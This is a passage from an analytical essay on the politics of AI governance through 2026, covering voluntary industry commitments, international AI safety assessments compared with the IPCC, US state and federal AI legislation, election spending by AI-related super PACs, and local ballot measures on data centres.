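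The evidence that publishing commitments opened them to public debate is stronger for 2023 and 2024 than for 2026. Because companies had put their promises in writing, Wang and colleagues could score them, parliamentarians could accuse Google of a breach, and reporters noticed when Anthropic removed a pledge. The companies still made the decisions, but citizens and the press had begun to argue about how they made them, so in Hay's terms the subject was in the private and public spheres at once.

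The 2026 accord supports public debate less than the 2023 commitments did. In 2023, companies promised to publish information about their models' abilities, limits and safety tests. Under the accord, auditors and internal teams report to a committee of the company's board. A company may well publish those reports, but the accord's four layers don't require it, so outsiders could find it harder to do for the accord what Wang and colleagues did for the earlier commitments.

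### From promise to duty, and promise instead of duty

Several voluntary commitments have become legal duties, as would be expected if promises prepare the way for law. Biden's 2023 executive order made part of the promise to share information legally binding. That duty has since ended, but the voluntary commitments outlasted it because nobody withdrew them. California and the European Union now require developers of the most powerful models to have safety frameworks like those that companies first wrote for themselves. These laws give companies a large role in setting the thresholds. The commitments thus gave legislators a model and influenced how much the laws left to companies.

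Promises can also acquire legal force without a vote. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's note on the accord, warns that voluntary commitments can over time shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. In a negligence case, for example, a lawyer could ask why a developer had no outside auditor when its six largest competitors had promised to hire one. Prosecutors may have a similar influence. On 3 December the Justice Department issued guidance on judging the compliance programmes of businesses that build or use AI. According to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026), the guidance emphasises monitoring and independent testing, both of which the accord also covers. A standard that companies helped to write could thus come to bind others through judges and prosecutors, with little involvement from legislators.

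At the launch of the White House's accord with AI companies, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, read the event as a sign that the United States would stick to self-regulation. Crowell & Moring noted that the White House took this course amid mounting calls for rules. British ministers had done something similar on a smaller scale, answering questions about compulsory testing by describing voluntary testing.

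In these cases politicians used a promise as a reason not to legislate, as the more careful form of the transfer reading predicts. They kept a decision from reaching the governmental sphere, so they did not have to remove it. It is harder to say how much difference the promise made. Trump had rejected guardrails on AI two weeks before the signing, so he might well have opposed a law even without the accord. The accord's signatories also left open the possibility of legislation, writing that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

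Five weeks after the accord was signed, voters gave Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. A committee with subpoena power could ask for the audit reports that the accord sends only to company boards.

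## International scientific assessments of AI risk

Unlike the audit reports that the White House accord calls for, the main scientific assessments of AI risk are public. The best known is the *International AI Safety Report*, which scientists write for governments, and the United Nations has had its own scientific panel since 2026. Neither group can bind a government or a company, so neither has taken a decision away from anyone. The worry is that by choosing which risks to assess and which remedies to discuss, the scientists may also be choosing what politicians argue about.

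### Who writes the Safety Report

At the Bletchley summit of November 2023, the countries present, the European Union and the UN agreed to support a scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who signed both of that year's open warnings. Staff of Britain's AI Security Institute and of Mila, a research institute in Quebec, run the secretariat. An interim report came out in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. All three cover general-purpose AI.

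*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how it is written. More than 30 writers draft the text, and outside specialists comment on early versions. The writers then send a combined draft to an advisory panel nominated by governments and international organisations, to senior advisers such as the economist Daron Acemoglu, and to reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers decide which comments to accept, and Bengio has final responsibility. The panel gives "technical feedback only", and no government approves the text.

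In the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) explained that he had kept companies out to avoid conflicts of interest. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) lists 14 firms as reviewers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and the 2026 edition lists OpenAI. Neither edition lists a trade union, although both have a section on jobs. A US Commerce Department official sat on the panel for the first two versions, but the 2026 edition does not list the United States among the nominating countries.

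Panel members who still disagreed with the interim report could ask to have their views noted at the end. Only Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, has comments there. He found the tone "excessively negative" and feared that readers would think the outlook bleak whatever anyone did. He also wanted future editions to cover regulation, democratic processes, and human rights assessments before companies deploy AI. Neither full edition has a section for differing views. Both still report that experts disagree, for instance about jobs, but readers can no longer see which government's nominee objected to what.

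### Remedies outside the scope

The scope of the interim report "does not include nontechnical (political, legal, or social) interventions", though Bengio calls these "equally important for addressing risks". The limit was reasonable because the writers had about six months, and experts from China, the United States, Saudi Arabia and the European Union would have struggled to agree on laws.

But the limit meant that the interim report offered policymakers remedies for only some of the risks it listed. Its chapter on reducing risk covers technical methods for making models behave as their developers intend, monitoring them, and protecting privacy and fairness. The chapter has no section on job losses, the gap between rich and poor countries, or the dominance of a few companies, though the report lists all three as risks.

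The limit also affected the forecasts. By design, they leave out how regulation might speed up or slow down AI, so in them the pace of progress depends mainly on computing power, data and better algorithms.

The interim report is still hard to fault for discursive depoliticization, because its conclusion states that "nothing about the future of AI is inevitable" and that societies and governments will decide who develops AI and who benefits. Most of the manifestos that discourse analysts have studied are less open about this. The report's weakness is that readers learn that choices exist but not what they are.

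Technical and political remedies also proved hard to separate. A passage on safety engineering praises the nuclear industry's method of calculating risks and comparing them with limits that a regulator has set. One advantage it gives is that "a publicly accountable body" defines what risk is acceptable. This is as much a constitutional arrangement as an engineering method, and it is close to what British MPs proposed for AI in November 2026.

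Later editions relaxed the limit somewhat. The 2025 edition still has a chapter called "Technical approaches to risk management", but the 2026 chapter is called "Risk management" and also covers legal liability, companies' incentives to release models early, and the difficulty of coordinating between countries. It explains that companies may invest too little in safety because harms to third parties cost them little. The chapter recommends no specific policy, but that explanation is much more useful to a legislator than a list of engineering methods.

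### What counts as a systemic risk

All three versions sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and *systemic risks*. Bengio and colleagues define systemic risks as those from the widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy. (The EU AI Act uses the term differently, for large-scale harm from a general-purpose model.) The category overlaps with structural risk, but it emphasizes the spread of the technology more than the incentives behind it. The table shows which topics had their own section under this heading.

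| Topic | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unequal capacity to develop AI across countries | Yes | Yes | No |
| Market concentration and single points of failure | Yes | Yes | No, but single points of failure appear among the challenges for policymakers |
| Environment | Yes | Yes | No |
| Privacy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Copyright | Yes | Yes | No |
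| Human autonomy | No | No | Yes |

According to Bengio's foreword, after extensive consultation the writers narrowed the scope to focus on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI's abilities and to avoid duplicating the UN panel. A footnote gives bias, the environment, privacy and copyright as examples of what they left out, and doesn't mention market concentration or the divide between countries.

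The writers justify the report's focus by arguing that policymakers most need help where scientific understanding is thinnest. This criterion sounds neutral and is sensible for a research agenda, but in a report to governments it can have the odd effect of excluding a harm because the evidence for it is good. Bias, which the interim report called "a well-evidenced problem", is an example. The British institute had announced a year earlier that it would not focus on bias, but Bengio's account of a consultation gives no reason to think that one decision caused the other.

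The section on jobs remains and includes many measurements. About 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones are "exposed" to general-purpose AI. The share of American workers using it rose from 30% in December 2024 to 46% by mid-2025. Studies in Denmark and the United States found no effect on total employment, while other studies found falling employment among young workers in exposed occupations. Four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on one freelance platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%.

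Exposure means only that AI could do or assist with some of the tasks in a job. Suppose a translation agency finds that each translator can now handle twice as much text. It could take on twice the work, halve its staff, or keep everyone on shorter hours for the same pay. The job's exposure score is the same in all three cases, and the owners, their customers and perhaps a union would determine which one happens.

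The assessment notes that firms able to produce the same output with fewer workers "may choose to reduce employment or wages", which presents these cuts as choices that firms make. It also explains that governments can steer AI towards creating work for people, and lists proposals to pace deployment so that workers have time to adapt. It adds that studies of retraining show mixed results.

The writers warn that AI may shift income from workers to shareholders, but they also leave out policy choices such as taxing capital more heavily, raising unemployment benefits or strengthening collective bargaining. They describe the central challenge for policymakers as supporting workers "without stalling productivity growth", which makes a contestable goal part of the description of the problem. Many economists would share this goal, but someone who would accept slower growth in return for more secure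 work would not be making a scientific mistake.

The treatment of concentrated power changed more. In 2024, Bengio and his team warned of "greater centralisation of decision-making in a few companies than ever before", and of companies or governments using AI for manipulation and control. They also described the "ghost work" of people in poorer countries who label data and moderate content for large technology firms. They said this concentration raised questions about governance but didn't mention competition law, public ownership of computing power or any other answer.

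The 2026 edition treats dependence on a few models mainly as a problem of reliability. If one model runs applications in hospitals, banks and schools, a single fault can spread to all of them. A regulator could deal with that by requiring each hospital to have a backup from another supplier, but this would not change who owns the suppliers or how much influence they have over governments. In his foreword, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw writes that the edition reviews "concentration of power", but no section has that title.

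### The climate panel as a model

International scientific assessments of AI risk are usually compared with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies founded in 1988. The IPCC aims to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. One of its three working groups assesses carbon taxes, emissions trading and regulation, comparing their costs and effects without telling governments which to adopt. The interim AI report could have assessed liability rules or licensing in the same way and remained neutral, although few such laws existed in 2024.

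Researchers who study the IPCC have found that political choices can enter through its scenarios, which describe how the world might limit warming. In 2015 the British climate scientist Kevin Anderson examined the 400 scenarios in the IPCC's database that gave at least an even chance of staying below 2°C. Of these, 344 assumed that people would remove carbon dioxide from the air on a large scale later in the century, usually by growing crops, burning them for energy and burying the carbon. The other 56 assumed that global emissions had peaked around 2010, which they had not.

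The models favoured carbon removal partly because they search for the cheapest path and give future costs less weight than present ones. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a cost of $100 fifty years away counts as about $9 today, so removing carbon later looks cheaper than cutting emissions now. But the right discount rate depends on how much we owe to people who will live then. The crops grown for removal would also need land that people already use. Silke Beck and Martin Mahony, who study the politics of climate science, argued in 2018 that the scenarios had made a speculative technology look like an ordinary part of climate policy before the public had debated it. The criticism had some effect. The IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming featured a path that used much less energy and did not rely on burning crops and burying the carbon.

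The 2026 Safety Report also includes four scenarios for AI in 2030, ranging from stagnation to rapid acceleration, prepared by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries. In the executive summary, Bengio and colleagues explain that progress might slow because data or energy runs short, or speed up because AI helps with AI research. They don't mention that governments or companies might decide to slow it down, as OpenAI and Anthropic briefly did later that year. They could have included this possibility without recommending it, and doing so would have shown readers the most disputed choice in AI policy.

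The two reports also differ in who controls the final wording. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, though the scientists can refuse changes that contradict the underlying chapters. In Berlin in April 2014, governments removed figures from the summary on cutting emissions that grouped countries by income. The figures drew attention to rising emissions in middle-income countries, and delegates knew that such groupings could affect countries' obligations under the next climate treaty. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped to lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained that governments had also cut about three-quarters of the summary's text on that subject. The full chapters, which few ministers read, kept the material.

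Governments find it harder to disown findings they have approved. In 2019, in a case brought by the campaign group Urgenda, the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the Netherlands to cut its emissions to 25% below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The judges relied on an IPCC estimate that rich countries needed to cut by 25 to 40%, which the Dutch government had repeatedly acknowledged in international negotiations. But governments can still resist findings after approving them. In December 2018, two months after governments had approved the summary of the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait stopped a UN conference from "welcoming" the report.

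Governments do not approve the text of the International AI Safety Report, so they cannot delete figures from it, as they did from the IPCC's summary for policymakers in Berlin in 2014. For the same reason, any government can say that it never agreed to the contents. The report therefore contains nothing like the IPCC finding that Dutch courts used to hold their government to an emissions cut of at least 25%.

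### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, together with the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments. In February 2026 it voted 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, to appoint the 40 members proposed by Secretary-General António Guterres. According to *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, a Reuters story carried by The Standard, members come from every region and serve three-year terms independently of any government, institution or company. Bengio co-chairs this panel too, with Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

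The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July 2026, days before the first Global Dialogue in Geneva. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists the report's seven subjects, which include the economy, the environment, human rights, democracy and child safety. The *Preliminary Report* therefore covers much of what the Safety Report dropped.

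The UN panel found that the United States has 75% of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%. The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) quotes Ressa telling reporters that "the power is concentrating". The panel also looked at whether rules work, a subject outside the scope of the interim Safety Report. WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026) reports its finding that more than 40 governance frameworks and sets of ethical guidelines exist, but that their effectiveness is rarely tested.

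The panel has been less strict than the IPCC about avoiding policy recommendations. Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* describes the panel's role as scientific, not regulatory, but quotes its finding that "stronger independent evaluation, international cooperation and common standards are needed", which is a recommendation, though an easy one to accept. The difficult questions are who would set the standards and who could punish a company that ignored them.

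Governments have reacted most strongly to the panel's existence. At the February vote, the American delegate objected that the UN was overreaching. Guterres took the opposite view in July, telling governments not to wait and warning that without shared rules they and their people would have less say in the outcome. The attempt to create a neutral body has therefore produced a political dispute over who should decide. In September, the United States agreed to talk directly with China about AI incidents.

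### What a consensus can hide

The National reports that the UN panel was cautious and required broad scientific consensus before it included a finding. The climate panel's experience shows a drawback of that rule. Its 2007 report projected that seas would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, but the range left out any future acceleration in ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica because scientists could not agree on how to model it. Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues argued in *Science* that year that a stress on consensus can hide such uncertainties, which may be what policymakers most need to know. For AI, the equivalent would be a danger that a third of the experts take very seriously and the rest reject.

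Consensus can also hide disagreements about values. Fourie (2025) argues in *Deciding How to Respond* that AI policy is too ambiguous and contested for a mainly technical approach, and that writing on responsible AI concentrates on risks at the expense of benefits to society. Fourie proposes three "spaces" instead: one where people agree on procedures, one where they argue over meanings, and one where somebody decides and is accountable for the decision. Fourie was not writing about the Safety Report, but the argument helps explain Seoighe's complaint about its tone. Evidence can't settle whether a report on AI should begin with dangers or benefits. Vaishnaw's foreword makes a similar point from India's position, where safety is closely tied to fair access to computing power and data.

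The case for international assessments is much the same as for the testing institutes, that legislators need information from someone other than the companies. It applies to more countries, since the UN panel found that most, including rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Urgenda's lawyers used the IPCC's figures to force a government to defend its policy in court, which brought the matter back into politics.

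The Safety Report has had a modest influence of this kind in California. After vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of academics for advice on regulating advanced AI. Their June 2025 report cited the Safety Report and its three groups of risks, and Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer wrote for both reports. State Senator Scott Wiener, who had introduced SB 1047, drew on the group's advice for a new bill, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

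The law covers much less than the assessment did. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving threats such as weapons, cyberattacks or a model that escapes its developer's control. Job losses and market concentration don't qualify. The law also set up a group to plan a public computing cluster, which could slightly reduce dependence on the big companies. The Safety Report did not cause this narrowing, since Wiener had introduced SB 1047, which had a similar focus on catastrophe, three months before the interim report appeared.

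## The return of open political conflict over AI since 2023

The disputes over SB 1047 and SB 53 came early in a much wider political conflict over AI. In 2023, researchers, executives and a few officials did most of the arguing about the dangers of advanced AI. By November 2026, candidates for governor and for the US Senate were campaigning against data centres, and two rival networks of AI donors had spent well over $100 million on elections. Voters in dozens of towns had also decided the terms on which the industry could build there.

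Political scientists call this growth of conflict *politicization*. In 2016 Pieter de Wilde, Anna Leupold and Henning Schmidtke, who studied disputes over European integration, broke it down into three things that researchers can measure. Kriesi, who also works on European politics, describes a growing consensus around them:

- *Salience* is how visible an issue is, for example in the news or in election campaigns.
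- *Range of actors* is how many kinds of people take part in the argument.
- *Polarization* is how far apart their opinions are and how strongly they hold them.

An issue is fully politicized when all three are high. A plane crash may dominate the news for a week without dividing anyone.

Polarization in this sense doesn't have to follow party lines. About 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day in April 1970, and that September the Senate passed the Clean Air Act by 73 votes to 0. Richard Nixon, the Republican president, and Edmund Muskie, a Democratic senator who hoped to replace him, competed to look tougher on pollution. Carmakers and environmentalists fought over the bill, but Democrats and Republicans did not take opposite sides. People who worry about politicizing AI safety mostly have in mind *partisan* polarization, the narrower case in which the parties do take opposite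 sides. Evidence of polarization in the broader sense is not evidence of partisan polarization.

### State laws on catastrophic risk

California's SB 1047 grew out of the debate over whether AI could cause human extinction. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the May 2023 statement on that risk, co-sponsored the bill. It would have required developers of the largest models to assess whether the models could help cause mass casualties, keep the ability to shut them down, and hire outside auditors. Among the opponents, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed existential risk as an illusion, and investors said the bill would punish small companies and people who share their models openly. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and the actors' union supported it. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed that California should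 guard against AI catastrophes, but objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, whatever people used them for.

A year later, California's SB 53 left out the shutdown requirement and outside audits that had been in SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed the new bill, and trade groups mainly argued that Congress should write such rules, so the debate was less about whether a danger existed.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. According to Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*, the bill required large AI companies to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state's attorney general. The companies also had to ensure that their models did not create an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of losses above $1 billion. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that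 brought it close to California's disclosure rules. By then the bill's sponsor, Assemblyman Alex Bores, was running for Congress, and a group funded by AI investors was attacking him in a television ad, which warned that he would empower "dysfunctional bureaucrats", cost New York jobs and "fail to keep people safe". The group did not deny in these claims that AI could cause a disaster, evidently because it thought attacking the regulator would win more votes than doubting the risk.

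In Utah the dispute was among Republicans. Doug Fiefia, a Republican, proposed a bill requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to a state office within 15 days. A House committee approved it without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia beat a sitting Republican senator in a June primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. He is also known for a law that lets people move their data between social networks, so the vote wasn't only about AI safety. But he clearly kept the support of many Republican voters after opposing a Republican White House over AI.

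### Who may make the rules

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law. AI companies would rather follow one national rule than fifty different ones. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in the states in 2025, 131 of which became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The association estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, based on its own assumptions about how fast firms would adopt AI.

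That article, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describe six attempts in thirteen months to preempt state AI laws.

| Date | Attempt | Effect on state AI laws | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Moratorium in a budget bill | A ten-year freeze | The Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
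| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | A Justice Department task force challenges them, and states with "onerous" laws lose some broadband money | No court ruling by late November 2026 |
| March 2026 | White House framework for legislation | One "minimally burdensome" national standard | Congress had not enacted it by late November |
| June 2026 | House draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat | A three-year freeze | 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing a three-year freeze |
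| July 2026 | Proposed statement by the Federal Trade Commission | Laws that conflict with federal regulation give way | The commission asked for comments |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, also by Obernolte and Trahan | No new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits or incident reports | In November Trahan proposed to let stricter state laws stand |

The proposed 2025 moratorium on state AI regulation was a real attempt at governmental depoliticization, and it failed publicly. It meets the baseline test, unlike the testing institutes and voluntary commitments, because elected state legislators already had the power to regulate AI and were using it. Congress had no comprehensive law to replace the state laws, so a freeze would have left many of those decisions to companies for ten years.

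Since then, the participants have argued mostly about who should decide. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports on a 1 December debate between Fiefia; Matt Schruers, the trade association's chief executive; and Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center. All three agreed that AI needs more oversight. Schruers complained that some states require age checks while limiting the personal information that companies may keep for those checks. Butler wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. Fiefia wanted the federal government to handle the catastrophic risks that cross state lines and the states to handle deepfakes, fraud and children's safety.

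Under Trahan's proposal, which lawyers call a floor, someone, often a judge, would still have to decide whether a state law is more protective than the federal one. People who lost the argument in a legislature could therefore continue it in court, which is the arena-shifting that Flinders and Buller described.

### A request from inside the companies

On 28 July 2026, about a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The 1,171 signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Dario Amodei also signed. The signatories warned that AI's abilities might soon grow beyond what people can understand or control, and that no company or country wants to slow down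 alone.

Employees at the world's biggest AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) describes them as urging the government to slow AI development, but their request was more modest. They wanted "the option to buy time", and they did not say who would decide to use it or who would bear the cost. The 2023 pause letter, by contrast, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

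The request widened the range of actors, because employees had spoken as a group and addressed a government directly. It produced little polarization among the companies. OpenAI said it agreed with potentially pacing development, and Anthropic was "glad to see broad agreement". But Trump, whose government the signatories had appealed to, argued against a slowdown that autumn. John Schulman, who left OpenAI and later co-founded another AI company, wrote beside his signature that laboratories should start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government gets involved. He thought this would be faster, but it would also leave the first draft of the rules to the companies.

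### Two networks of AI money

OpenAI's staff clashed with the company's leadership over election money. Greg Brockman, the company's president, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. He planned to give another $25 million but backed out after what NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* calls massive pushback from employees.

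Leading the Future wants light federal rules to replace state ones, while its rival, Public First, wants stricter oversight. The table combines figures from NDTV Profit with federal records cited in Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main donors | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, Greg Brockman | Anthropic, which gave half of the $80 million raised |
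| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |

The success rates are weak evidence of which message voters preferred, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would probably have won anyway. Much of the spending also did not add to public argument about AI. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) describes an ad for a Texas Republican that praised "American technology investment" in the race with China but never mentioned AI.

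The networks fought hardest over Bores. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him in the Democratic primary of June 2026, and groups that favour AI safety spent more than $19 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher by about four points. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* is rightly cautious about calling his defeat a victory for the industry. The retiring congressman and the governor had endorsed Lasher, and former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg had put at least $10 million into supporting him. The attacks also made Bores better known. Lasher supported a national moratorium on building data centres, and in his victory speech he told the "two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either.

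Big donors can influence politicians without winning many races, if other candidates conclude that backing an AI bill will bring heavy spending on ads against them. In 2024 Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry, spent more than $40 million against Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio, partly to warn other politicians. Brown lost that year but won a Senate seat in 2026. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, Florida's incoming Republican governor, who then supported state AI regulation.

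Money on this scale shows that the stakes are high, but it is weak evidence that a wider range of actors is involved. A few rich people and one company supplied most of it, and both networks promote AI.

### What voters decided in November 2026

The votes on data centres involved far more people. Voters in ten states considered 41 local measures on 3 November and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. Harwood, North Dakota, was the exception. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, and that voters in Joliet, Illinois, backed restrictions by nearly 80%. Its claim that voters everywhere else banned construction or halted all planned projects is too strong, because many of the measures applied only above a threshold, typically 25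 megawatts of electrical demand, or for a limited period such as 180 days, and some were advisory.

Residents knew that data centres were being built somewhere, and they contested who would pay for the electricity, who would live with the noise and pollution, and who had the right to refuse a data centre. Some measures required a local vote before anyone could build one.

Data centres were also an issue in statewide races. According to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, Democrats who had campaigned partly on a moratorium won the governorships of Texas and Georgia. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas had promised to make the state the centre of AI development, but as opposition grew he announced that it would stop issuing new permits for data centres. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, found that some permits were still being issued,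 and his opponent, Gina Hinojosa, said the pause was "in name only". Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that a growing number of Republicans made similar reversals.

It is hard to say how far AI decided these elections. In an NBC exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor, but they were rating an issue the pollster had raised. In a Wisconsin poll that ranked voters' concerns, data centres came below the cost of living, immigration and the economy. A president's party also usually loses seats in a midterm. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology policy group, called talk of an AI election "wish-casting", while an investment analyst told Reuters that the results looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump. The local measures are better evidence because voters answered a question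 about a single subject, though only in towns where somebody had cared enough to put it on the ballot.

After the election, Democrats disagreed over whether to set up a special committee on AI, partly because, as Lau and colleagues report, some incoming chairs did not want to lose jurisdiction over the subject.

### Has AI become a party issue?

The parties' leaders have diverged on AI. Trump has backed data centres and opposed state AI laws, and many Democrats campaigned against both positions. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler quote a Republican lobbyist who concluded that the message about beating China had not resonated where the party needed it to. Trahan may go ahead with her bill without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes by the end of November.

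Voters divide much less along party lines. Most Republicans also oppose new data centres near them, and polls on AI regulation show majorities for it in both parties. In November, House members of both parties founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Abbott would have gained by defending data centres if the parties had polarized over them, but he reversed himself and tried to take his opponent's position, and the two argued about which of them was sincere. Data centres in Texas were close to what the political scientist Donald Stokes called a *valence* issue, on which most voters want the same thing and choose the politician they trust to deliver it.

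By late 2026, AI was a major political issue in some places, and a much wider range of people were arguing about it than in 2023. Opinion was sharply divided between the industry and its critics, but only partly between Democrats and Republicans.

### Where the conflict came from

The legislative fight over AI began with warnings of catastrophe. People who had warned of extinction helped write SB 1047, and the RAISE Act was a response to the same concern. Leading the Future chose its first target because he had sponsored the RAISE Act.

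The larger public conflict began with electricity bills and air pollution. Mother Jones traces much of it to Memphis, Tennessee, where Black-led groups challenged the pollution from a data centre built by Elon Musk's company xAI and the lack of public oversight. Jamil Davis, an organiser in northern Florida, found that when he asked people about their lives before asking them to vote, utility bills and data centres almost always came up. *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) observes that Democrats had already won state elections in November 2025 by demanding that technology companies pay more for their own energy. The National Law Review's list of local voters' concerns includes power, land, tax incentives and a say in approvals, but not machines escaping control. This conflict would probably have happened without the extinction statement.

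The conflicts over AI risk and data centres came together during 2026. Towns could vote on data centres but not on whether a company trained a more powerful model, so data centres gave people with many different fears about AI something to act on. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who now runs a group concerned with AI safety, thinks data centres represented people's fear of losing their jobs to AI as well as their concern about energy prices. Candidates also combined the subjects. After winning re-election in Georgia, Senator Jon Ossoff attacked technology executives who build bunkers while warning that their products could cause human extinction. He used their warning to raise a question of class, which post-political theorists would not have expected an apocalyptic message to do.

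Talk of extinction therefore did not crowd economic complaints out of politics, but efforts to address some present harms still suffered setbacks. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 aimed to prevent discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. In May 2026, after xAI and the Justice Department had sued, the state replaced it with a law based on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center said the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements.

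### The case for keeping safety out of party politics

David Krueger, who wanted to keep discussion of existential risk clear of subjects that become "too political", had already helped make this case in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda he wrote with Andrew Critch. It lists politicization as one way discussion of existential safety can break down, and draws a comparison with climate change. In the late 1990s, Gallup found Republicans and Democrats about equally likely to say that global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, against roughly two-fifths of Republicans, although the evidence had grown stronger.

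If AI safety went the same way, one party might come to oppose it as part of its identity, and protections could disappear after each change of government. *ARCHES* also points out that societies usually learn from using a technology prematurely and correct the mistake afterwards, which they could not do after an extinction. On that view, even a few years of neglect by a hostile government could do harm that no later government could correct.

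The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones describe a related danger. A small circle of officials, legislators and interest groups often controls American policy on a subject for years and changes it slowly. Then a crisis or a new way of describing the problem brings the subject into national politics, where policy can change suddenly and in either direction. In gun control, for example, activists took over the National Rifle Association in 1977 and shifted its focus from hunting and marksmanship to defending the right to bear arms. State gun laws have since diverged widely.

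In *Seductive Salience*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht objects to the political salience of AI even without partisanship. He argues that once voters care about AI, politicians attach it to their existing fights, so a policy's fate comes to depend on inflation or feelings about billionaires. His example is a bill by Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, which he considers badly designed and almost certain to fail. He thinks redistribution to workers who lose their jobs will never pass without public pressure, so people should have good proposals ready when that pressure arrives. But he wants experts and companies to settle rules on frontier safety and international treaties quietly and soon, because these need precision and a slightly wrong version may do more harm than none.

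Leicht also suggests that groups on both sides use their campaign money to persuade politicians to talk about something else for a while. Few writers on AI risk propose societal depoliticization so openly. He says the democratic objection keeps him up at night, but answers that elected representatives may reasonably work out a solution during their term and let voters judge the result afterwards.

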